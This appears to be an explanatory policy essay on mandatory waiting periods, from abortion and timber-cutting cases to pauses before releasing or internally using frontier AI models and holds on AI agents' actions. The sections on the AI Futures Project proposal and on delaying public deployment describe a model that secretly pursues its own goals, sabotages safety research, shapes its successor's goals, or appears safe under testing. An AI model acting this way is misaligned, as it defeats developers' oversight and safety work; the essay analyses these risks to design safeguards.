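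Both supporters and opponents of the law used these results to make their case. KUER (2016) reported that Gayle Ruzicka, president of the Utah Eagle Forum, a conservative group, pointed to the 8% who had changed their minds. Steve Eliason, a state lawmaker who defended the wait, told KQED that there would be "multiple extra kindergarten classes as a result". FOX 13's *Utah lawmaker defends 72-hour waiting period for abortions* (2016) reported that Karrie Galloway, who ran Planned Parenthood in Utah, said every obstacle to health care is a burden.

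The 8% doesn't measure the effect of the wait, because the study had no comparison group and some women change their minds without a wait. In earlier studies of clinics with little or no wait, 2–7% of women who came for an abortion didn't have one, a figure that includes miscarriages. The closest equivalent in Utah is about 11%. But 11 of the women who were still pregnant had said at the first visit that they would prefer to have the baby, and without them the figure is between 7% and 8%. The wait may have changed a few minds or none.

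Women who were unsure at the first visit were the most likely to continue the pregnancy. Of those surveyed at that visit, 70% preferred an abortion and felt little conflict about it, so most women didn't need the extra time. Roberts and colleagues point out that clinics already encourage women who are unsure to take longer.

Women subject to the 72-hour rule waited eight days on average, most often because the clinic had no earlier appointment. Only 6% of those who waited longer than the law required said they had wanted more time to think.

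Several state courts have recently ruled against mandatory waits before abortions. A Michigan appeals court threw out a 24-hour wait in November 2026 (McNamara, 2026, *Appeals court finds Michigan abortion restrictions unconstitutional under voter-approved amendment*). A Kansas judge struck down that state's waits in August (Kaminski, 2026, *Kansas judge strikes down long list of abortion restrictions*). A Wyoming judge rejected a 48-hour wait because the state hadn't shown a compelling interest in it (Law360, *Wyo. Judge Nixes 3 Abortion Care Limits As Unconstitutional*).

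### People act before the rule binds them

Advance notice gives people who would be hurt by a decision time to prepare for it. It also gives people whose behavior a rule is meant to restrict time to do what the rule will forbid.

The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird of the southern United States, nests in old pines. The Endangered Species Act bars landowners from damaging the habitat of a listed species that lives on their land, but they may cut suitable pines that have no woodpeckers. In the 1980s, a single colony could prevent an owner from harvesting timber worth $30,000 to $200,000 (in mid-1990s prices), so owners had a strong reason to cut before birds moved in.

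Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners did this, using 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina surveyed in 1984 and 1990. They estimated the chance that an owner would cut a plot, taking account of the age, type and value of the trees. For 50-year-old pines, the chance was 44.1% with no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average. A small number of owners probably made large changes, since the average would fall by three years if one in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70.

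Lueck and Michael estimate that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 acres for this reason, enough for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. The law also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting, and nobody knows which effect was larger. Most areas with many colonies are in the Sandhills, so other regional differences may explain some of the gap. But in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang also found that owners close to known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut.

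These owners were worried about birds arriving, not about a rule with a starting date, so the study shows that people act ahead of a restriction but not how much a formal notice period adds. A later episode is closer to a waiting period. *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reports that owners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, began clearing mature pines after the US Fish and Wildlife Service told residents it was mapping woodpecker habitat.

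Landowners in the same state rushed to drain wetlands on a much larger scale. Citing a newspaper report, Lueck and Michael write that after regulators proposed stricter rules, landowners developed 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount of wetland in a few months. Owners drained thousands of acres between June 1998 and March 1999, according to EPA's *Federal and State Agencies Coordinate Enforcement Action in North Carolina* (1999). The North Carolina Division of Water Quality described the draining as unregulated, so some owners may have been using a gap in the existing law instead of trying to finish before a new one took effect. The division's new policy applied only to draining after 1 March 1999.

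Governments announce some measures with immediate effect to prevent a rush to act before the measures apply. Suppose a government said that a unit of its currency, now worth one dollar, would be worth 80 cents next month. Anyone could change 100 units into $100 today and change the dollars back into 125 units next month. So many people would do this that the central bank might run out of dollars before the month ended. Governments therefore usually deny that they plan to devalue until they do it. The price freeze of the 1970s raised the same problem.

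People are likely to rush to act before a rule takes effect when they can act quickly, gain a lot by acting early and keep the gain afterward. A legislature can stop them from keeping the gain by applying the rule from the day it is announced, even if it takes months to finish writing it. But people then have to obey the rule before they know its final wording.

Another option is to reduce what people lose when restrictions apply to them. In 1995 the wildlife agency started a program that let owners avoid further restrictions by protecting the woodpeckers they already had. Lueck and Michael expected the program to make early cutting less attractive.

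### The delayed decision would have stopped a harm

If a new rule would protect people, a wait before it takes effect prolongs the danger. Silica dust, which workers breathe in when they cut stone or concrete, causes lung disease. In 2016 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued a rule to limit exposure, which it estimated would prevent more than 600 deaths a year once it had its full effect. Construction companies had until June 2017 to comply. The agency then put off enforcement for another 90 days, saying that employers needed more guidance.

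At 600 deaths a year, a 90-day delay comes to about 150 deaths. The true figure for this delay is probably lower, because the 600 also covers workers outside construction and some companies would have complied on time anyway. Such a delay is easy to accept politically because the deaths would come many years later and nobody could trace any of them to those three months. The delay could still have been worthwhile if the guidance helped companies protect their workers better afterward, by enough to outweigh three months of exposure.

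Delay can also make a later rule harder to adopt. Lin (2016) argues in *Preliminary Injunctive Regulation* that when governments act too late, new technologies and the groups that profit from them become entrenched. By then, companies have built factories, customers depend on the product, and there are more people to lobby against a rule. An ordinary US regulation can take years to write, so a fast-growing technology may be well established before the agency finishes.

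Waiting can be partly irreversible if a technology becomes hard to remove while an agency deliberates. This complicates the case for waiting before an irreversible choice, which assumes that both options stay open. The agency has to compare what it would learn by waiting with how much harder it would be to act on what it learned.

Lin proposes that agencies issue temporary rules quickly and then take comments on a permanent version, much as a court can freeze a situation before trial. The legal basis would be the good-cause exception, which Lin wants agencies to use for "urgencies", hazards that need a prompt response but aren't yet emergencies.

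If courts accepted a slow Congress or slow rulemaking as good cause, as Lin suggests they should, agencies might abuse it, because almost any agency could make that claim about almost any rule. Lin found that the Environmental Protection Agency had claimed good cause nearly 900 times in about 20 years, mostly to correct errors or make other minor changes. Only a handful of cases involved emergencies or urgent situations. This shows that the agency was restrained under the existing rules, which courts read narrowly, but it is weak evidence of how the agency would behave under the broader standard.

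### Remedies and how people misuse them

There are four common ways to reduce the harm from a wait.

- **An emergency exception** lets someone skip the wait. South Korean courts can waive the divorce wait for a victim of violence, and Minnesota police can waive the gun wait for a buyer who faces a threat.
- **Early release** ends the wait once the reviewer has finished, as in mergers. It works only if there is a reviewer, since nobody can certify that a buyer has finished cooling off.
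- **An interim measure** protects people while the full decision is pending. The risk is that it becomes permanent, as some interim final rules have.
- **A shorter wait for reversible decisions**, or a cancellation window instead, limits the delay where mistakes are easy to correct. The reviewer then has to be able to tell which decisions are reversible, and the person deciding has a reason to describe them that way.

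The problem with all of these is that people who expect the reviewer to stop them have the most to gain from avoiding the wait. In the earlier worked example, 10% of actions are bad and a reviewer stops 60% of those, but the wait breaks even if the reviewer stops only 20%. If two-thirds of the people planning bad actions falsely claimed an emergency, the reviewer would stop just 20% of bad actions and the wait would do almost no net good, even though fewer than 7% of all actions would have used the exception. A low rate of use therefore doesn't show that an exception is harmless. An inspector would have to check what kinds of decisions went through it.

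An exception is harder to abuse if it depends on a fact that anyone can check. According to Myers, Texas waived its two-trip requirement for women who lived more than 100 miles from the nearest clinic. Nobody had to judge whether a woman's reasons were good enough. But fewer than 10% of Texans lived in counties that qualified, and a woman without a car who lived 60 miles away still had to make two trips. A broader test, such as "undue hardship", would have covered her, but somebody would have had to judge each claim.

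Requiring someone else to approve an exception prevents people from exempting themselves from the wait, as the president did by declaring an emergency over arms sales in 2019. But approval takes time, which a person in an emergency lacks. If the action is reversible, it is better to let it take effect immediately and have it lapse unless a reviewer confirms it by a set date. Someone with a false claim would then gain only a few weeks. Later review can't work for a gun sale or a currency devaluation, because the harm may be complete before the review starts. For those, lawmakers have to choose between delaying some people in real emergencies and exempting some with false claims.

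### Choosing the length of a wait

Many waits are round numbers, such as 30 days or 72 hours, with no obvious connection to what anyone does in that time. A legislature could choose more carefully by following these steps:

1. Decide what should happen during the wait and who will do it. If there is no answer, don't impose one.
2. Find out how long that takes in practice, including the time before the reviewer first sees the case.
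3. Estimate the harm that each extra day does, using the delay people really experience. In Utah that was eight days, not three.
4. Lengthen the wait only while another day prevents more harm than it causes.

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the last step works. As in the earlier example, bad actions cause an average loss of 10 if nobody stops them.

| Length of wait | Share of bad actions stopped | Average harm prevented | Net gain if each day costs 0.1 | Net gain if each day costs 0.3 |
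|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 days | 30% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 days | 55% | 5.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 30 days | 60% | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| 60 days | 65% | 6.5 | 0.5 | −11.5 |

When the harm from delay is 0.1 per day, 20 days is the best of these lengths. A longer wait lets the reviewer catch a few more bad actions, but not enough to justify delaying everyone else. When the harm is 0.3 per day, none of these waits is worth having. Cutting the wait from ten days to five makes things worse in both cases, because the reviewer has barely started by day five. A short wait chosen as a compromise between a long wait and none can therefore be worse than either.

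The harm from delay doesn't always grow at a steady rate. For a woman near her clinic's time limit for an abortion, one more day may do more harm than the previous ten. Average harm across all patients would hide this, so a legislature should look separately at people close to a deadline, and exempt them or let them go first.

A uniform waiting period will also be too long for simple cases and too short for hard ones. Merger law deals with this by setting a short initial wait that the agency can end early or extend. The same design could work wherever a reviewer examines each case, as long as extending the wait takes some effort. If reviewers could extend waits without giving a reason, an overworked office would probably extend most of them.

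## Should new AI models wait before release or internal use?

A wait before an AI model's public release gives outsiders time to test the model and fix software it could help people attack. It does little about dangers that begin inside the company, where staff may already be using the model to build the next one. A wait before internal use addresses those dangers more directly. Anthropic, a leading US developer, adopted such a wait in November 2026, but it is voluntary and lasts only 14 days.

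### The 30 days in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", AI models with advanced abilities in attacking and defending computers (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests.

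Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days". This period comes "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many reports wrongly describe it as 30 days before public release.

The mistake matters because a covered model can go through three stages. At first only the government has access. Then trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together, get early access so that they can strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure. The public gets access in the third stage. The order sets no length for the partners' stage, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days. It may also wait less, because the 30 days are a maximum and companies don't have to take part.

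Strictly speaking, the order doesn't create a waiting period. It also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under this part. A May draft would have given the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

The time is useful mainly for preparation. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, or help the hospital fix the flaws first. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. If rural hospitals and local utilities install the patches before criminals get the model, the delay prevents harm even if nobody blocks the release. A voluntary framework can do some good as long as companies join it and the patches arrive in time, though thirty days is short for a small hospital with hardly any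 technical staff.

Preparation works less well against other dangers. Nobody can immunize people against a new disease in a month, and software patches don't help if a company loses control of its own model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to go further and has called for mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research.

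### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The US government asked OpenAI to delay a release before the framework existed. In late June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a release in advance. The request was prompted by cybersecurity concerns and came out of conversations with the national cyber director's office and the White House's science policy office.

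Altman also said that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". This is an approval requirement rather than a waiting period, so a customer has no access until the government approves it.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the administration's system de facto licensing. The GPT-5.6 release shows why the term fits. The order gives the government no power to enforce its requests, but a company that refuses one may face something stricter. Around the same time, the government used export controls to delay Anthropic's Claude Fable, as the essay *Beware delaying public deployment* describes.

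Officials finished the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. Conner wrote on 13 October that it remained unpublished. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested several American models before release.

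The secrecy makes the framework hard to evaluate. Researchers can't compare models that went through the government's review with models that didn't unless they know which are which. A hospital can't plan repairs around a preview period if it doesn't know that one has begun. There may be good reasons to keep the tests classified, since a published test could show attackers what to look for, but they don't apply to the length of the access period or the definition of a trusted partner.

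### How long outside testers get

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most kinds of serious risk and most evaluation methods. Chen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes the code and collects what companies and testers have disclosed about how long testers actually had. Chen compiled the list with an AI model, spot-checked it, and advises readers to verify the entries against the original documents, so the figures below are provisional.

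| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | About 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

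GPT-5 comes closest to the European standard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received a first version on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model exactly 20 business days later, on 7 August. METR's evaluation took only about three weeks of that time. The British institute had 15% of the standard time for Claude Opus 4.6.

These models may not be typical, because Chen could list only those with a disclosed duration. The testers may also have examined a different version from the one the company released. Starting earlier would give testers more time but make this problem worse, because companies keep changing a model until shortly before release.

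Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, less than two weeks before the launch on 5 February. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. The company could still truthfully report that an outside group had examined the model.

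A mandatory minimum would help these testers. The company now picks the release date, and a tester who needs two more weeks can only ask for them. The European figure is closer to a recommendation than a deadline, because the code allows less time when that is enough.

Developers can also give testers more time without delaying the release. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They can follow a model through training and prepare their experiments before it is finished. But they still need time with the final version, since the last stage of training can change how a model behaves.

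### Anthropic's 14-day wait

AI companies use their newest models to help develop the next ones, for example by writing code and running experiments. In recursive self-improvement, each model speeds up work on the next. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei says models can't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but could soon do so.

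On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. The wait covers only research that would make future models more capable, and staff can use the new model for safety and security work from the start (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). That exception is sensible because testing the model is the main useful thing anyone could do in the two weeks.

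Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every leading company. The Straits Times attributes the difference from Anthropic's own wait to pressure from investors and competitors. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, but a law would delay them all. Anthropic may lengthen its wait later, but Parekh notes that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

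Fourteen calendar days contain ten working days, half the number described as appropriate in the European code. No outsider has the authority to extend the voluntary wait, either. If METR's evaluators found something alarming on day 13, they could warn Anthropic, but Anthropic would decide whether to go ahead. Amodei's proposed law would require testing by the government or by licensed third parties, who could block both releases and internal training.

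Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Meanwhile, it moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count is a poor measure of how much safer the company is, since one serious flaw can matter more than a thousand trivial ones. But a postponement that depends on progress has an advantage over a fixed 14-day wait, because it can be extended if the work falls short.

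### Wang's proposal: a wait that starts with a fingerprint

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Wang, 2026) sets out a rule for a legislature to adopt. A developer could not use a checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after filing its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

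The developer would save checkpoints throughout training and send the auditor the hash of each one it might want to use. It would then test that checkpoint for the required period before letting employees use it widely. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. Wang expects it to lengthen because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many copies work together, during long tasks, or when the model has a memory.

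The fingerprint is a hash of the model's weights, so changing even one weight would almost certainly change it. A company therefore couldn't test one model and secretly use another. But the hash doesn't show what the company is doing with the weights, so the auditor would also need to see records of which models employees are using.

The developer could keep training a checkpoint during its wait. Wang considered pausing training too, but rejected the idea for two reasons. Developers would save fewer checkpoints for testing if each one halted training. Researchers would also keep discovering better methods during the pause, so capabilities might jump once training resumed.

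A family of models would come under the rule as soon as any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A company couldn't avoid the rule by making many small improvements, because they would add up. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt, which keeps harmless models out. A developer that wrongly said its model wasn't covered would face a penalty, though Wang doesn't specify its size. The penalty would have to be large, since the developer would be the first to judge whether the rule applied.

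In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, and only to respond to a specific incident. For example, the developer may have just trained a patched model that could counter a harmful model already causing damage. A standards body or the legislature would then have to confirm or revoke the permission within a set time. This is much narrower than the good-cause exception in US rulemaking, because it specifies one model, one purpose and an outside decision-maker. It would be safer still if the permission lapsed unless confirmed.

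The rule could discourage repairs. Suppose testers find a flaw on day 80 of a 90-day wait, and the developer corrects it by training the model a little more. The corrected model has a new hash, so it has to wait another 90 days, while the flawed version's wait would end in ten. Wang mentions that the clock could instead start from any checkpoint sufficiently similar to the final one. That would solve the problem, but somebody would have to judge similarity, and a small change in training can sometimes change a model's behavior a lot. A shorter second wait, with tests aimed at whatever changed, might be a reasonable compromise.

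### The AI Futures Project's proposal: only older models may do AI research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, proposed a much longer delay. *How to pace the US frontier* would let a company use a model for AI research and development only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A week before the proposal, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

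The company could immediately sell the model or let employees use it for other work. So the rule restricts one activity, while Wang's restricts almost every internal use. The waiting period also starts at a different point, the end of training. The developer controls when that is and can describe it in its own favor. If a company gave a ten-month-old model a large update, a regulator would have to decide whether the waiting period started again.

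Auditors would enforce the rule by checking what models do inside the company and deciding whether it counts as AI research. The group thinks auditors could manage this after some trial and error. Many cases would be unclear. For example, an engineer who asks a new model to speed up a database may be helping customers or the team that trains the next model.

Ideally, testing, safety research and monitoring would be exempt. But much research improves both safety and capability, so a company could continue capability work by labeling it safety research. If the exemptions were too complicated or too easy to abuse, the group would drop them. Another option is to let new models do safety research with only a fixed share of the company's computing power, and to require the company to publish the results. A company would then gain little from secretly using that share for capability work, because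 its competitors would get the results too.

| | Anthropic | Wang | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Perhaps 9 months |
| Clock starts | End of training | Filing of the hash with an auditor | End of training |
| What has to wait | Research to make future models more capable | All internal use except safety testing | AI research and development |
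| Exceptions | Safety and security work | One named checkpoint in an emergency | Possibly testing, safety research and monitoring |
| Who enforces it | Anthropic | An auditor, with a penalty not yet decided | Auditors with access to the company |

The AI Futures Project worries most about a model that secretly pursues goals of its own. If such a model does much of the company's research, it could sabotage safety work or train the next model to share its goals. A nine-month lag delays when any model used for the research is capable of this. It also gives outsiders months to use each model and find its faults before the company uses it for research.

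The group doesn't regard the lag as the best possible rule, because a fixed period delays a safe model for as long as a dangerous one. If a company caught a model trying to shape its successor, it should withdraw the model until there was a solution, however long that took. The group would therefore prefer a cap on each company's overall risk, as estimated by independent assessors. But risk estimates are a matter of judgment, which makes them much easier to dispute than a date. Companies would put pressure on the assessors, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

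### How much would a wait slow AI progress?

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait before each new AI model could do AI research would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days in total. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Each wait delays progress by less than its own length because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

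A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let *a* be the speed of research with the old model, *b* the speed with the new one, and *w* the length of the wait in days. During the wait the company misses w(b − a) of progress. Once it has the new model, it needs w(b − a)/b days to catch up, so each wait delays it by

**w × (1 − a/b)**.

Suppose the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model makes it twice as fast. A 60-day wait then delays the company by 60 × (1 − 1.8/2) = 6 days. If the new model made research four times as fast, the delay would be 33 days. The delay for one model never exceeds the wait, but the delays add up because every new model has to wait.

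The formula also supports the AI Futures Project's claim that delays under its rule are long when each model is much better than the last, which is when rapid self-improvement is most dangerous, and short when progress is gradual. People who doubt that AI will soon accelerate its own development should therefore expect the rule to do little damage. A nine-month lag has a much larger effect than a 60-day one, because the company has to work with a model that may be several generations old.

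Amodei argued in September that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would gain less time than that. Their exact number of days means little, because it depends on a forecasting model with many uncertain assumptions. Their explanation is more convincing, because it holds whenever the previous model is nearly as good as the new one.

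A wait can do more than delay a model, though. If testers find in the first ten days that a model sabotages research, and someone then keeps it out of the research team, the benefit doesn't depend on whether the total delay is 37 or 126 days. A short wait with good tests and a reviewer who can block the model's use could prevent more harm than a long wait without them.

### The gap between what companies and the public have

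*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying only public release can make some risks worse. It describes a company that uses a new model internally to develop a more capable one, releases the more capable model, and then repeats the process. An AI takeover might happen after a release, but the model that did the research would already have determined its successor's goals. A test just before release may come too late to change those goals, especially if the successor is clever enough to appear safe.

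Meanwhile, the public and most of the government don't know what AI can do, because they see only older models. The company's leaders, and any officials they confide in, have abilities nobody else has. Outside researchers can't study the newest models either. Anthropic first deployed a version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released it to the public four months later. According to the essay, this was probably a mistake, because the risk of global catastrophe from models at that level is low.

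In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, Brinton estimates from a METR chart that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about 5 points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. Brinton proposes that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research, with no fixed waiting period. A company would have to release a better research assistant in order to use it, which would give it a strong reason not to let the gap grow. It would also have a reason to release dangerous models early, which is a serious weakness. Brinton accepts that the rule alone wouldn't be enough to control the pace of development.

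Under the nine-month rule, the public could use a new model for AI research before its developer could. If a company released a model one month after finishing it, the public would have it for eight months before the company could use it to build other models. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 can only lengthen the time a developer has a model before the public does, because the order doesn't restrict what the developer does internally while the government examines the model.

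Other laws delay release without setting a number of days. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from the start of 2027. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists both laws, along with the EU's AI Act, among the policies that could widen the gap. Writing a report probably adds little delay for a company that has already done the tests. The larger delays so far have come from companies' own caution and government requests.

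Anthropic's current 14-day wait and postponed training slow down its internal work. But the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, according to Parekh. If that pause lasts for months, employees will still be using models for research long before the public sees them.

### Misuse and competition with China

The best reply to the objection is that some harms do begin with release. A criminal who wants to attack a power grid or build a biological weapon usually can't use a model that only the developer has. Delaying release keeps the model away from such people while defenders prepare or the developer improves its safeguards.

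*Beware delaying public deployment* says that delay helps against misuse in the near term, but that its effect over one to five years is unclear. People learn what a model can do by using it, and defenders, like attackers, need access. Long delays followed by a sudden release could leave everybody less prepared than a series of smaller releases would. The effect may differ by field. In computer security, early access is valuable to defenders because they can use the same model to find and repair flaws. In biology, attackers probably have more of an advantage, but a company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests without taking much away from defenders.

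This makes the staged release in Executive Order 14409 a more reasonable precaution against cyberattacks than against the other dangers. It gives trusted partners some of the benefit of early access without giving criminals access too. But these partners can't replace a full release, because a few dozen organizations won't find everything that millions of users would.

Releasing a model also helps competitors, who can use it for their own research or train their models on its answers, a shortcut called distillation. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of releasing models early, though it tentatively concludes that the benefits are greater.

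Chinese companies are the competitors that worry American policymakers most, because a US law wouldn't bind them. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, so a 126-day delay would use up at least half of it if China kept its current pace. But the group argues that China would slow down too, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, and a 126-day delay would use up about a third of that time. The group adds that the US could speed up again if China were about to overtake it, and that racing ahead with weak security might let Chinese spies steal the results.

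This reply works less well for a rule that restricts internal research but not public release. Under the nine-month rule, an American company could release its best model in January but couldn't use it for AI research until the autumn. A Chinese company with access could use the model that way immediately, because the rule wouldn't apply to it. Developers might block AI research in the public version, as Anthropic has begun trying to do, but the block might miss distillation, which can look much like ordinary use.

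A suspensive wait on both internal research and public release would avoid this imbalance, but it would also keep the model from defenders and the public. An agreement with China would avoid it too, and the AI Futures Project would prefer one. Until there is one, a legislature has to choose which danger to guard against less. The wait before internal research is probably the better place to start, because outsiders now see least of that stage and a short wait would delay progress by only weeks. A reviewer should be able to extend the wait for a stated reason, as in merger law, since neither 14 days nor nine months will be right for every model.

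## Can the actions of AI agents be held for human review?

Software can easily hold an AI agent's action until a person has reviewed it, but it is much harder to get people to review enough actions carefully. AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks such as paying bills or writing code, can propose thousands of actions a day. In one test, people who approved a coding agent's commands one at a time stopped only about one in seven of the dangerous ones. Holds are therefore most promising for a small number of serious, irreversible actions.

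### How a hold works

Suppose an agent that handles a company's bills is about to pay $8,000 to a new supplier. Under a hold, it can't send the money itself. It submits a record of the exact payment, including the amount, both accounts and the invoice. Software outside the agent's control freezes that record, alerts a reviewer and starts a waiting period of perhaps 24 hours. The reviewer can release the payment early, refuse it or let the period run out.

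The reviewer needs to see the real action, because the agent's own summary of it may be wrong. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser for agents in which software reads the recipient and the amount from the form the agent is about to submit. The agent can't submit the form without the user's approval, and just before submission the software checks that the details still match what the user approved.

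A hold needs a default for actions that nobody has reviewed by the time it ends. If these actions go ahead, the hold stops nothing when the reviewer is absent, but if they lapse, it blocks every action, including good ones. A hold that lets unreviewed actions lapse is in effect an approval requirement with a deadline, like the opt-in rule proposed for Australian doorstep sales.

The better default depends on how often the actions are bad and how much harm they do. As before, let *p* be the chance that an action is bad, *G* the gain from a good one and *L* the loss from a bad one. Letting an unexamined action go ahead is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and letting it lapse is worth nothing. Going ahead is therefore the better default when

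**p < G / (G + L)**.

In the earlier example, with a gain of 20 and a loss of 100, actions that nobody has reviewed should go ahead as long as fewer than one in six are bad. If the loss were 10,000, they should lapse once more than about one in 500 were bad.

The default also affects how many reviewers a company hires. If unexamined actions lapse, a company with too few reviewers loses some of its agents' work, so it has a reason to hire more reviewers or have its agents propose fewer actions. If unexamined actions go ahead, the company loses nothing by understaffing until something goes wrong. The drawback of letting actions lapse is that managers will press reviewers to approve them in bulk as the deadline approaches.

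### Which actions to hold

Holding every action for review would make an agent impractical, since it may click and scroll hundreds of times to book one hotel. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them. Developers label each kind of action in advance as always, never or possibly irreversible. The user has to approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, while actions that never are, such as scrolling, go ahead without approval. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, because one button may open a menu and another may buy a plane ticket. For these actions, an AI model looks at what the agent proposes and decides whether to ask the user.

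This design is least reliable when an action is uncertain, because the model may mistake a purchase for a harmless click and let it through without human review. A company that relied on the design should have people check a random sample of the clicks that the model let through.

Reversibility alone is also an imperfect guide to what people should review, and it makes more sense to hold actions that are both hard to undo and capable of serious harm. Nobody can unsend a routine email confirming a meeting, but holding it would waste the reviewer's attention. A change to a hospital's booking system may be easy to reverse and still cause trouble within an hour.

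Magentic-UI also lets the user edit the agent's plan, and the agent can't begin until the user accepts it. Reviewing one plan takes less effort than reviewing fifty steps, although an agent can still carry out a sensible plan badly. The prototype can run several tasks at once, and Mozannar and colleagues think the main limit on this is people's ability to oversee all the agents.

### Prescriptions in Utah

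In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. For about the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterward on a daily basis. From then on, a physician reviews a sample once a week.

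Only the first stage holds prescriptions for review, and because that hold has no fixed length, it is an approval requirement rather than a waiting period. In the later stages, a patient may have started using the cream before anyone checks the prescription. That seems reasonable for mild acne, because a patient can usually stop using a cream without lasting harm, but it would be much less reasonable for a drug whose first dose can do serious damage.

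The state relaxed its licensing rules to allow the pilot, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm. The company must also send the state monthly reports, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

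A hundred patients is too few to reveal rare mistakes. If physicians find no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. After 600 cases without a serious error, it could still be as high as 0.5%. Nolla says it also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations. The state should loosen the review only if the rate of serious errors is low enough, however many patients the system has treated.

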